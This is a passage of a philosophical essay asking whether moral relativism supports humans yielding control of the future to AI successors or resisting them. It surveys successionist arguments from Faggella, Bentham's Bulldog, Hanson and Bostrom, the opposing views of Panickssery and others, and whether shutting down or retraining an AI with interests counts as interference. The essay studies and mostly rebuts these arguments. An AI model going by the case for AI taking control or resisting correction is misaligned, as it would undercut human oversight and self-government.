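But the distinction depends on what counts as harm, and the Superhappies could accept it and still interfere with us. They observe that adult humans have theories about the value of pain, whereas a child with a broken finger just wants the pain to stop. The crew argue much the same about Babyeater children. The cases do differ. A broken finger is much less bad than a month of agony followed by death, and human children usually grow up and can say whether they would rather have been spared their childhood troubles, while ninety-nine in a hundred Babyeater children never can. Humans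 can reasonably treat these differences as decisive, but Superhappies, who feel the child's pain themselves, may not. Carlsmith accepts that his liberalism is not a neutral arbiter and that people must use particular human values to decide where the boundaries lie.

### Lewis's conditioners

Williams thought that people who doubt the objectivity of their values have reason not to bind future generations to them. C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer, took a harsher view in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in *On the abolition of man* (2024). Lewis imagines a generation that gains the power to decide what all later generations will value, and he calls the few people who would use this power the conditioners. Conditioners who believed in an objective moral law would be like old birds teaching young birds to fly, because the same law would apply to teachers and pupils. Without that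 belief, they would be like poultry-keepers, shaping the young for their own purposes. Lewis concludes that without belief in objective value, all rule is tyranny and all obedience is slavery.

If Lewis is right, the restraint of people who deny a neutral standard is worth little, because any influence they have on their descendants' values is tyranny. Carlsmith replies that this wouldn't show that objective values exist, only that it would be bad if they didn't. Lewis's view would also make ordinary parents tyrants. Small children don't yet have settled values for their parents to respect, so parents who teach them to share are partly forming their values, whatever the parents think about metaethics.

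Carlsmith also thinks Lewis confuses two ways of influencing the future. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create someone who cares only about paperclips. You can divert it to another button, which will create someone who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. Carlsmith says that diverting the boulder wouldn't enslave this person, who could deliberate and choose as freely as anyone else. It would be very different to break into the house of someone who already loves paperclips and rewire their brain while they slept.

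This distinction is useful, but it doesn't rule out every kind of tyranny. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who populates the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. None of them has been brainwashed, yet something has clearly gone wrong. So he also looks to ordinary norms about whether people consent to an influence, understand it and can avoid it. Offering someone an argument is different from reprogramming them, even if both change their mind. Believing in objective values wouldn't remove the need for these norms, since a Christian who is certain of the truth can still oppose the Inquisition.

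Sometimes even reprogramming may be justified. Carlsmith imagines that you see a Nazi about to shoot five children, and your only weapon is a dart that would make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may use it. But your justification is that the Nazi is about to commit murder, not that his values differ from yours, so you may not use the dart on a peaceful collector of paperclips.

By this reasoning, someone could use the dart on a Babyeater who was chasing a child. The crew's idea of altering the children so that they never want to eat their own is harder to judge. It wouldn't override any desire the children already have, but it would deliberately end an ancient way of life. The Superhappies' plan for humans is closer to rewiring the person asleep in their house, because it would change adults who already know what they value, many of whom would rather die than be changed.

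### Treating others as we would want a stronger species to treat us

Akon also refrains from attacking because he thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A reader commenting on the third part, *Super Happy People*, opposed war with the Babyeaters on similar grounds. The next species we meet might be stronger than us and dislike our values, and the reader asked how we would want it to treat us.

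One weakness of this argument is that the stronger species may neither know nor care how we treated the Babyeaters. The golden rule also gives different answers depending on whose position we imagine ourselves in. If we were Babyeater parents, we would want the humans to leave, but if we were their children, we would want the humans to rescue us quickly. Reciprocity between the two ships can explain why Akon shouldn't fire first, but it doesn't cover the children, who have made no bargain with anybody.

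In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the golden rule to ask which unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that are not trying to do what humans want, might be good successors. According to the later commentary *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, he separated this question from that of which AIs can suffer. We could owe a being kindness without having any reason to put it in charge.

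Christiano's thought experiment, which he regards as an implausible plan, starts with a simulation of Earth. Humans run it until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then decide whether to show its members the real world and hand over control. The argument for doing so goes roughly as follows:

1. If we were the simulated civilisation, we would want our simulators to let us out.
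2. Other civilisations may face the same choice, and some of them may be deciding about beings like us.
3. We would benefit if they let out beings who would do the same in their place.
4. So we should follow that policy ourselves.

The policy is selective, because humans would first test whether the simulated civilisation was nice, meaning it would give control to simulated aliens of its own rather than risk extinction. In the discussion of his post, Christiano suggested letting its members out with whatever probability we think they would follow the same scheme. If we thought there was a 70% chance that they would, we would let them out with 70% probability. A civilisation that handed control to anyone would be a bad choice, because choosing it would amount to choosing its unknown successor.

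Moving from step 3 to step 4 is controversial because our decision can't cause a distant civilisation to do anything. It can matter only if civilisations that reason alike tend to decide alike, so that by choosing a policy we are in some sense choosing it for them as well. Decision theorists disagree about this. Christiano regards the golden rule as an intuition that comes before any such theory. Another participant worried about double counting if we both cared about the aliens directly and expected something in return for helping them.

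The test might also be hard to carry out. A critic argued that we understand alien societies too poorly to predict what they would do with real power, and Christiano himself noted that the aliens might realise they were in a simulation and deceive us. He was still fairly optimistic, because humans could rerun the simulation under many conditions and recruit some of the aliens to explain the others.

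A Babyeater civilisation might pass a test of reciprocity. The Babyeaters keep faith with strangers who have not broken their norms, and they might well hand control to simulated aliens rather than die out. If humans let them out for that reason, the winnowing, in which they eat their children, would spread across the universe. The test measures how a civilisation treats others in its own position, and the children are never in that position. Humans who cared about the children would have to add a further condition based on their own values. Christiano seems to leave room for this, since he thinks we probably won't be happy with a successor unless we value the satisfaction of its preferences for its own sake.

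Reciprocity gives us no reason to spare beings that would never spare us, of which Clippy is the standard example. Some of the practical benefits Carlsmith sees in restraint are also doubtful here, because they mostly arise between parties of comparable power, as Harman's bargains do. But niceness in Carlsmith's sense doesn't depend on getting anything back. He thinks we should be nicer than Clippy even though he knows Clippy gives our preferences no weight.

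Carlsmith's liberals may still use force against anyone, including Clippy, who tries to kill them or take what is theirs. He also warns that a future could respect everybody's boundaries and still contain no love, joy or even consciousness, so people who care about these things need enough power to preserve them. Niceness changes how we treat Clippy when we are not defending ourselves. Suppose humans had disarmed it and could, at little sacrifice, leave it one barren planet to turn into paperclips. Niceness would give them a reason to do so where reciprocity would not, though they could reasonably refuse if they thought Clippy would use the planet to rearm.

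## AI successors: what relativist premises add to the case for yielding or resisting

Some people now want humans to hand control of the future to AI, and others want to prevent it. Hardly anyone on either side argues from relativism. Supporters mostly appeal to objective or impartial value, and opponents mostly appeal to what humans care about. Those arguments are the best place to start in finding out whether relativism would help either side.

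### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who researches the AI market, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". According to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means a mind so capable and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humans, decide how life develops. About a hundred people discussed the idea at a symposium near the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella held another symposium in New York in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

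In New York, Faggella suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel afterwards that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

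Some successionists, including Faggella, are more careful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that they explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

The argument about the flame relies on impartial value, since it assumes that experience matters equally, whoever has it. Faggella's definition of a worthy successor instead depends on what *you* would gladly prefer, so an AI could be worthy by one person's standards and unworthy by another's. A relativist could accept this definition, but if you would gladly let an AI's ends prevail, those ends are not alien to you.

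### Handing over to AIs that reflect

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a much more detailed case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where the blogger was a visiting scholar. The blogger argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and quicker than people. The blogger also argues that AIs should change their values in response to moral arguments, because every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours is probably making some too.

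Under the proposal, we should hand over control only if we have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy and have stable preferences. They should also have shown good judgment in smaller matters, such as running a company. The blogger thinks it would be extremely bad to give control to an AI with "unrecognizably alien values".

Bentham's Bulldog compares three possible worlds. In an optimal world, AIs pursue the right values. In a compromise world, they pursue a compromise among reasonable values. In an unguided world, nobody systematically pursues any particular set of values, much as now. The blogger guesses that a compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world would have less than 10% of the value of a compromise one, and so less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

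One objection to yielding is that AIs might discover moral truths that seem horrible to us. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will change drastically anyway unless somebody locks them in, and that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in distant galaxies. The blogger also argues that we already have a reason to follow moral truths, because they describe roughly what we would care about if we had reflected ideally. Similarly, someone about to drink something they don't know is poisoned has a reason not to drink it, because they would not want to if they knew more.

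If there are no moral facts, the AIs should act on a compromise among the views humans would reach on reflection. Suppose 50% of people would come to want the greatest total welfare, 30% would care only about benefits to particular people, and 20% would think an extra life good only if it is happy enough. The AIs would then decide as a parliament would if its seats were split in those proportions.

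Neither reply implies that humans should yield to alien ends. An end that humans would adopt after ideal reflection is unfamiliar rather than alien, and a compromise among reflective human views consists of human values. The exception would be a moral truth that even well-informed, reflective people would not care about. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should follow objective value in such a case, but a relativist does not believe in such truths and so cannot use this advice.

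The compromise is the part of the proposal that relativists could accept, but it has problems too. Giving every reflective human an equal share of the seats is a democratic principle, which people can reject without making a factual mistake. Some people may also prefer a morality that leaves some inconsistencies unresolved. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if rationality doesn't require coherence, good AI philosophers won't care much about it. But the blogger also suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are good at philosophy. Philosophers tend to prize consistency, so they might select AIs that do too, whether or not rationality requires it.

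### Hanson's unaligned descendants

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of the future. His argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* goes roughly as follows:

1. Human cultures can vary enormously.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy.
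3. Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.
4. So our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, with or without AI.

In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill us all. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that we can't predict what an AI will want once it is far more powerful than it was in training, and that few possible minds are happy or embody anything of value. Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that this argument would count equally against any human descendants whom selection or training had changed.

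He also thinks we should regard AIs as family. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues that people now pass on most of what shapes their descendants' behaviour through culture, not DNA. We are giving AIs our laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. He concludes that they are literally our descendants, and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

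This last argument is weak. Natural selection also favours people who have as many surviving children as they can, and hardly anyone considers that a reason to do so. The comparison with human descendants is better, but it only shows that people should be consistent, and they can be by worrying about both AIs and descendants. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith points out that if human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, people who care about the future would have a reason to steer human values as well, a conclusion he finds uncomfortable. He also doubts that AIs will share our values just because we train them to fit into our economy, or that laws will go on protecting humans once AIs have most of the power.

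In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation about AI in which Hanson asks why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, as we choose for ourselves. Of the arguments for accepting AI successors, this one is the most like the old inference from relativism to tolerance. It works only with the bridge premise that each generation should choose its own values. But an AI does not choose the values it starts with, because its makers train it. Hanson himself says that we raise children to be like us and let them choose only some things for themselves.

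In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another reason not to insist on human values. He suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", roughly the most influential beings in the universe. It might then be unwise and arrogant to insist that our own norms prevail at any cost. A relativist can accept that such norms might exist, but they would be the norms of another, much larger group. Humans might comply for their own human reasons, out of prudence or respect for their neighbours.

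### People who refuse

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery admits it would be hard to defend a definition of moral value that requires biological humans. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she says she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

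Panickssery accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses the change. She thinks our evolution from chimps was like this. She contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

Panickssery does not think everyone ought to share her preferences. She says it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, though she expects that most people want humanity to continue. One reader replied that people also have hardwired urges to hurt their opponents, and that they work hard to sideline those urges. This shows that a biological origin is not enough to recommend a preference. But Panickssery still endorses her preference after thinking about it, while the reader does not endorse the urge to hurt people.

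Other people refuse to yield because they think we should preserve existing valuable things, even when something better could replace them. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that some philosophers take this attitude to humanity. *Alignment and succession* describes an ideal forest whose trees grow handholds for climbers, with fireflies, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack people. The writer would love such a forest but wouldn't want it to replace every other one. Someone who feels the same way about humanity could admit that a successor would be better in many respects and still not want it to replace us.

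Samuel objects to Faggella's cosmic perspective because she thinks value is always value *to* someone, and we are valuable to ourselves. Bernard Williams takes a similar view in "The Human Prejudice", where he permits humans to side with their own kind without claiming that humankind has any cosmic importance. Samuel's objection is not a complete reply to Faggella, though, because if AIs were conscious, their lives would presumably be valuable to them.

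In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) complains that even optimistic visions of a future with superintelligence leave little room for human self-determination. She describes a man at one of the big AI labs who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He would prefer something else, but he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence and sees no alternative once it arrives. He is resigned to the AI's rule rather than tolerant of it, and his resignation gives people who still think they have a choice no reason to yield.

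The dispute has recently reached the leaders of the AI companies. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, the blogger Connor Williams (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has denied that he or the company supports a handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public.

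People can oppose AI successors without wanting humanity to stay as it is. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but want posthumans to replace our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of us.

The main positions rest on different premises. The arguments for Faggella's flame and for reflective AIs depend mostly on impartial or objective value. Hanson and Bostrom rely more on the idea that human values have no special standing. Panickssery appeals only to what she and people like her care about.

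| Position | Main premise | What is left of it if relativism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Flame of consciousness | Experience matters equally, whoever has it | A reason for people who already care about experience impartially |
| Reflective AIs | AIs can find the moral facts, or a good compromise if there are none | The compromise |
| Mind children | It is arbitrary to favour humans over their AI descendants | A reason for people who want each generation to choose its own values |
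| Cosmic host | Human norms may have no priority over those of a larger community | Prudence, and respect for the community among people who value it |
| Preference for one's own kind | People care about humanity and their descendants | Everything, but only for people who have the preference |

### The relativist argument for yielding

None of these writers sets out the argument that relativism requires humans to yield. Written out in full, it would go like this:

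1. Moral judgments are true only relative to some framework, and no framework is the single correct one.
2. A successor with alien ends would have a framework that approves of those ends.
3. So its ends would not be worse than ours in any sense that is independent of frameworks.
4. So humans would have no good reason to prevent it from pursuing them. **(This step fails.)**
5. So humans ought to let it take control.

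Step 2 is an assumption, since a successor might have goals without a morality. And if an AI did develop an ethics nothing like ours, this would not establish step 1. *Meta-ethics and AI* points out that two kinds of being could have very different ethics without relativism being true. But suppose both steps are correct.

Step 4 follows only if a good reason has to hold independently of every framework. A relativist can't accept this requirement, because step 1 implies that no moral reason meets it. If the requirement were correct, a relativist would have no good moral reason to feed her children. She does have one, by her own standards, and her reason to stop a successor from starving them is just as good.

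Step 5 would not follow even if step 4 were true, because having no reason to do one thing does not oblige anyone to do the alternative. If the "ought" in step 5 is meant to apply to everyone, whatever their framework, the argument also contradicts its own first step, as vulgar relativism does.

We could repair the argument for yielding by adding a moral principle, for example that nobody should act against another agent's ends unless their reasons for doing so hold in every framework. This principle would forbid humans to resist a successor that wanted to cover the Earth with pentagons. But it would also forbid the successor to clear our cities, because its reasons for making pentagons do not hold in our framework. Very few people would accept the principle, since it would also forbid us to stop an arsonist who sincerely valued fires above everything else.

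### The mirror argument for resisting

People who want to resist might try to turn relativism to their own advantage:

1. Moral judgments are true only relative to some framework, and no framework is the single correct one.
2. So no framework-independent fact makes it wrong for humans to resist a successor.
3. So humans may resist it by whatever means they like. **(This step fails.)**

Step 3 fails because, for a relativist, "may" needs a framework as much as "wrong" does, so the absence of an absolute prohibition is not a permission. Suppose a gentle successor governs one asteroid and has never harmed anybody, and some people want to destroy the successor as a precaution. Their own morality may well forbid them to kill harmless beings. If it does, the absence of an absolute prohibition does not exempt them.

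If the lack of an absolute prohibition let humans resist an AI successor by any means, it would also let the successor conquer them by any means. Inferring permission from that lack is much the same mistake that Mussolini made.

A much better argument for resistance is that humans care about their children and their freedom, a particular successor would destroy both, and so humans have a reason to stop it. But this argument has no relativist premise, and an objectivist could accept every step. Relativism helps only against a critic who says that human concerns don't count unless they are objectively valid.

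### What Harman, Wong and Williams imply about a successor

If nothing about human life could motivate a successor, it would be like Harman's visitors from outer space. We could not make the inner judgment that it ought not to attack us, but we could still fight it. If Hanson is right that AIs will inherit human friendship and law, however, a successor might share enough of our motives for us to make that judgment. Whether we can make it therefore depends on the particular AI's motives.

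Harman's view also lets us criticise the people who build a successor, whatever the successor is like. Most builders love their families and don't want them killed, so if they built an AI that killed everybody, we could say that it was wrong of them, even if we couldn't say that it was wrong of the AI.

Harman's account of bargaining raises a problem for the deal in which humans keep the solar system. Humans have much that the AIs would want before a handover, but afterwards they might have nothing that the AIs couldn't take. Only the AIs' own values would then make them keep the deal. A reader of Panickssery's post proposed a similar deal, in which people with ordinary values get everything within a billion light years and people with transhumanist values get the rest. Another reader answered that those with ordinary values would not want to risk everything they care about to give the others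 a small chance of utopia.

Wong's justification principle protects only beings that can respond to reasons, so we would owe no justification to a machine that built pentagons as automatically as a thermostat switches on a boiler. If a successor reasoned well but shared none of our values, we would owe it a justification, though most people would think humanity's survival outweighed this duty, as it did with Harman's visitors.

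If the successor accepted the principle too, it would have the same duty towards us. Before displacing humans, it would have to ask whether it could justify doing so to them if they were rational and informed. Panickssery's refusal does not depend on any factual mistake, so the successor would have a prima facie duty not to displace her. It might decide that other duties mattered more, but it could not dismiss her objection just because her values were human. A successor that rejected the principle would not have this duty, but it could hardly invoke the principle against us.

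Wong's principle also applies to humans who want to hand the future to AI, since they would be handing over everyone's future. At the New York symposium, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". A successionist who accepts Wong's principle owes everyone outside that room a justification for the handover.

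Bentham's Bulldog offers several arguments for handing power to AIs. We already let elected representatives decide for us and don't let children vote, and on some views only the quality of decisions matters, not who makes them. Digital minds might also be so numerous that a handover would benefit billions of them for every human it disenfranchised. These arguments are serious, but a rational and well-informed person who values self-government for its own sake could reject them.

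Williams's relativism of distance gives even less support to yielding. An AI civilisation a million years from now might be so remote from us that words like "good" and "bad" would not apply to its outlook, but people today would still have to decide whether to start building it. Similarly, a woman may have no opinion about whether the samurai's outlook was good and still refuse to raise her son as a samurai. Humans a million years from now might be just as remote, so suspending judgment does not favour AI descendants over human ones.

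### Creating a successor and encountering one

Cortez found the Aztecs already living in Mexico, and the crew in Yudkowsky's story found the Babyeaters already eating their children. Unless someone else has already made an AI successor, humans would have to build it, so there is nobody to tolerate when they decide whether to do so.

To interfere with someone is to act against what they are doing or trying to do. If engineers decide not to build an AI that makes pentagons, or build one that loves music instead, they do not interfere with anyone, because the pentagon-maker does not exist and has no plans to frustrate.

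Hanson makes a related point in Quillette by imagining that people on Earth stop anyone from leaving because they fear that people in space will eventually dominate them. He thinks it might make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but that a general hostility towards people in space makes no evolutionary sense before there are any. He is right that hostility would have no target yet. Tolerance wouldn't either, so a duty of tolerance can't oblige us to build the successors he hopes for.

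A successor might be glad we made it and object that we had nearly prevented its existence, but neither reaction shows that we should make it. Carlsmith observes that basically everyone who comes to exist is glad that the process that created them did not aim at someone with different values. This would be true even of beings who wanted to maximise suffering. People who believe that creating happy beings is good in itself do have a reason to build happy AIs, but that reason has nothing to do with tolerance.

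A law against building successors would interfere with the people who want to build them, though, including Faggella and the AI companies. Anyone who accepts the justification principle owes them a justification too, and the obvious one is that they would be putting everyone else's lives at risk. Most of them could accept it if they believed the risk was real. The researcher who doesn't mind if humanity dies out might not, but a duty to protect everyone else could still outweigh his objection.

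The other peculiarity of AI is that a successor's ends would be partly our own work. AI companies choose what to train their systems on and which behaviour to reward, whereas the Spaniards had no part in creating Aztec religion. A Tatar who had taught his son to raid villages could not reasonably have asked the villagers to leave the boy alone out of respect for his values. AI companies likewise can't treat their systems' ends as a foreign tradition that they have discovered and must respect.

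Relativists have a special reason to care which ends a successor gets. *Against Coercion* (2026) identifies two ways an AI might come to share human morality without anyone forcing it to. The AI might discover moral truths, if these are as objective as mathematical ones, or it might adopt the values that evolved in humans as part of its own view of the world. Even if moral truths are objective, the paper claims only a decent chance of agreement, because it is an open question what those truths are and how anyone would discover them.

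A relativist can't rely on the AI to discover an objective moral truth. Unless the AI adopts human values on its own, it will share them only if people manage to instil them. So relativists should, if anything, be more careful than objectivists about the ends they give an AI. People who think relativism makes all ends equally acceptable would expect the opposite.

It may be hard to give an AI the ends we intend. Hanson thinks we can learn more from training about what AIs will want than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, and that we will have a long time to observe AIs and reward the behaviour we want. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, developers have much less control over an AI's ends, but they can still decide whether to build it.

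The line between creating a mind and changing one is also not very clear. In a footnote, Carlsmith warns that present methods of training AI do not look like creating a mind from scratch, and raise much more serious worries about brainwashing. Developers repeatedly adjust the same system. Nobody knows how to tell when it would come to have preferences of its own, but if that happened partway through, later adjustments would change the preferences of somebody who already existed.

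### When the successor has interests

Once a successor exists and may have interests, humans could wrong it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks our relation to conscious robots would be more like that between parents and their children than that between strangers. He and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that an AI deserves the same consideration as we do if it does not differ from us in any morally relevant way. They leave open which differences are relevant. Kantians might look at the capacity to reason, and utilitarians at the capacity for pleasure and pain.

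A relativist will say that the moral framework determines which differences between humans and AIs matter. Humans still can't ignore the AI whenever they like, because if their own morality condemns causing pain, and the AI feels pain, they have a reason not to hurt it. But having an ethics of its own would not be enough to give the AI rights. *Meta-ethics and AI* explains that whether it does depends on the moral theory. For example, if a theory gives rights to anyone who respects the rights of others, a successor would have rights if it respected human rights, but would need some other claim to them if it didn't.

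Shutting a successor down or retraining it could now be interference, and people who value restraint would want a justification for it. If the successor were willing to cooperate, they would also have Wong's reasons to look for a compromise. But people can owe a successor consideration without owing it control. If a young man wants to burn down the village, his parents should make sure he gets food and a fair trial, but they should also take away his matches. Humans might similarly owe a dangerous successor the gentlest effective form of resistance, such as pausing it instead of deleting it. And if people expect to have to fight a successor, its interests give them a further reason not to create it.

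Consideration is harder to separate from control when there are many AIs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds ordinary political rights, in keeping with the liberal tradition, and observes that they could become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. Humans who believe that every person should have a vote, and that these AIs are persons, might then have to yield control by their own principles. But they would yield because they value equality, not because they are relativists. They could avoid the problem if they decided early enough to limit how many such minds they create.

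### What neither side can claim

Relativism does weaken what both sides can claim. A relativist can't support a handover on the grounds that a successor's ends would be absolutely better than ours, or oppose one on the grounds that they would be absolutely worse. If Faggella were a relativist, he could say that a galaxy full of blissful AIs would be better by the standards of people who value bliss wherever it occurs. A relativist opponent could say that a galaxy full of pentagons would be a terrible waste by nearly all human standards.

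Relativism weakens the case for reflective AIs further. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to produce an optimal world only if there are moral facts, so relativists can't hope for the extra value such a world is supposed to have. They can still compare the compromise with an unguided future by values that most humans share, and the compromise might well be better. But they have less to gain from a handover, so they would reasonably accept less risk to bring it about.

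Relativism doesn't weaken Panickssery's position, because she never claimed that her preference for humanity to continue was objective. But she and other relativists who share it can't tell the researcher who is content with human extinction that he has overlooked an objective moral fact. They can ask him whether he has really imagined the deaths of the people he loves, and tell him that what he is helping to build is wrong by standards he probably shares. If he doesn't share them, they can still vote for a law that stops him.
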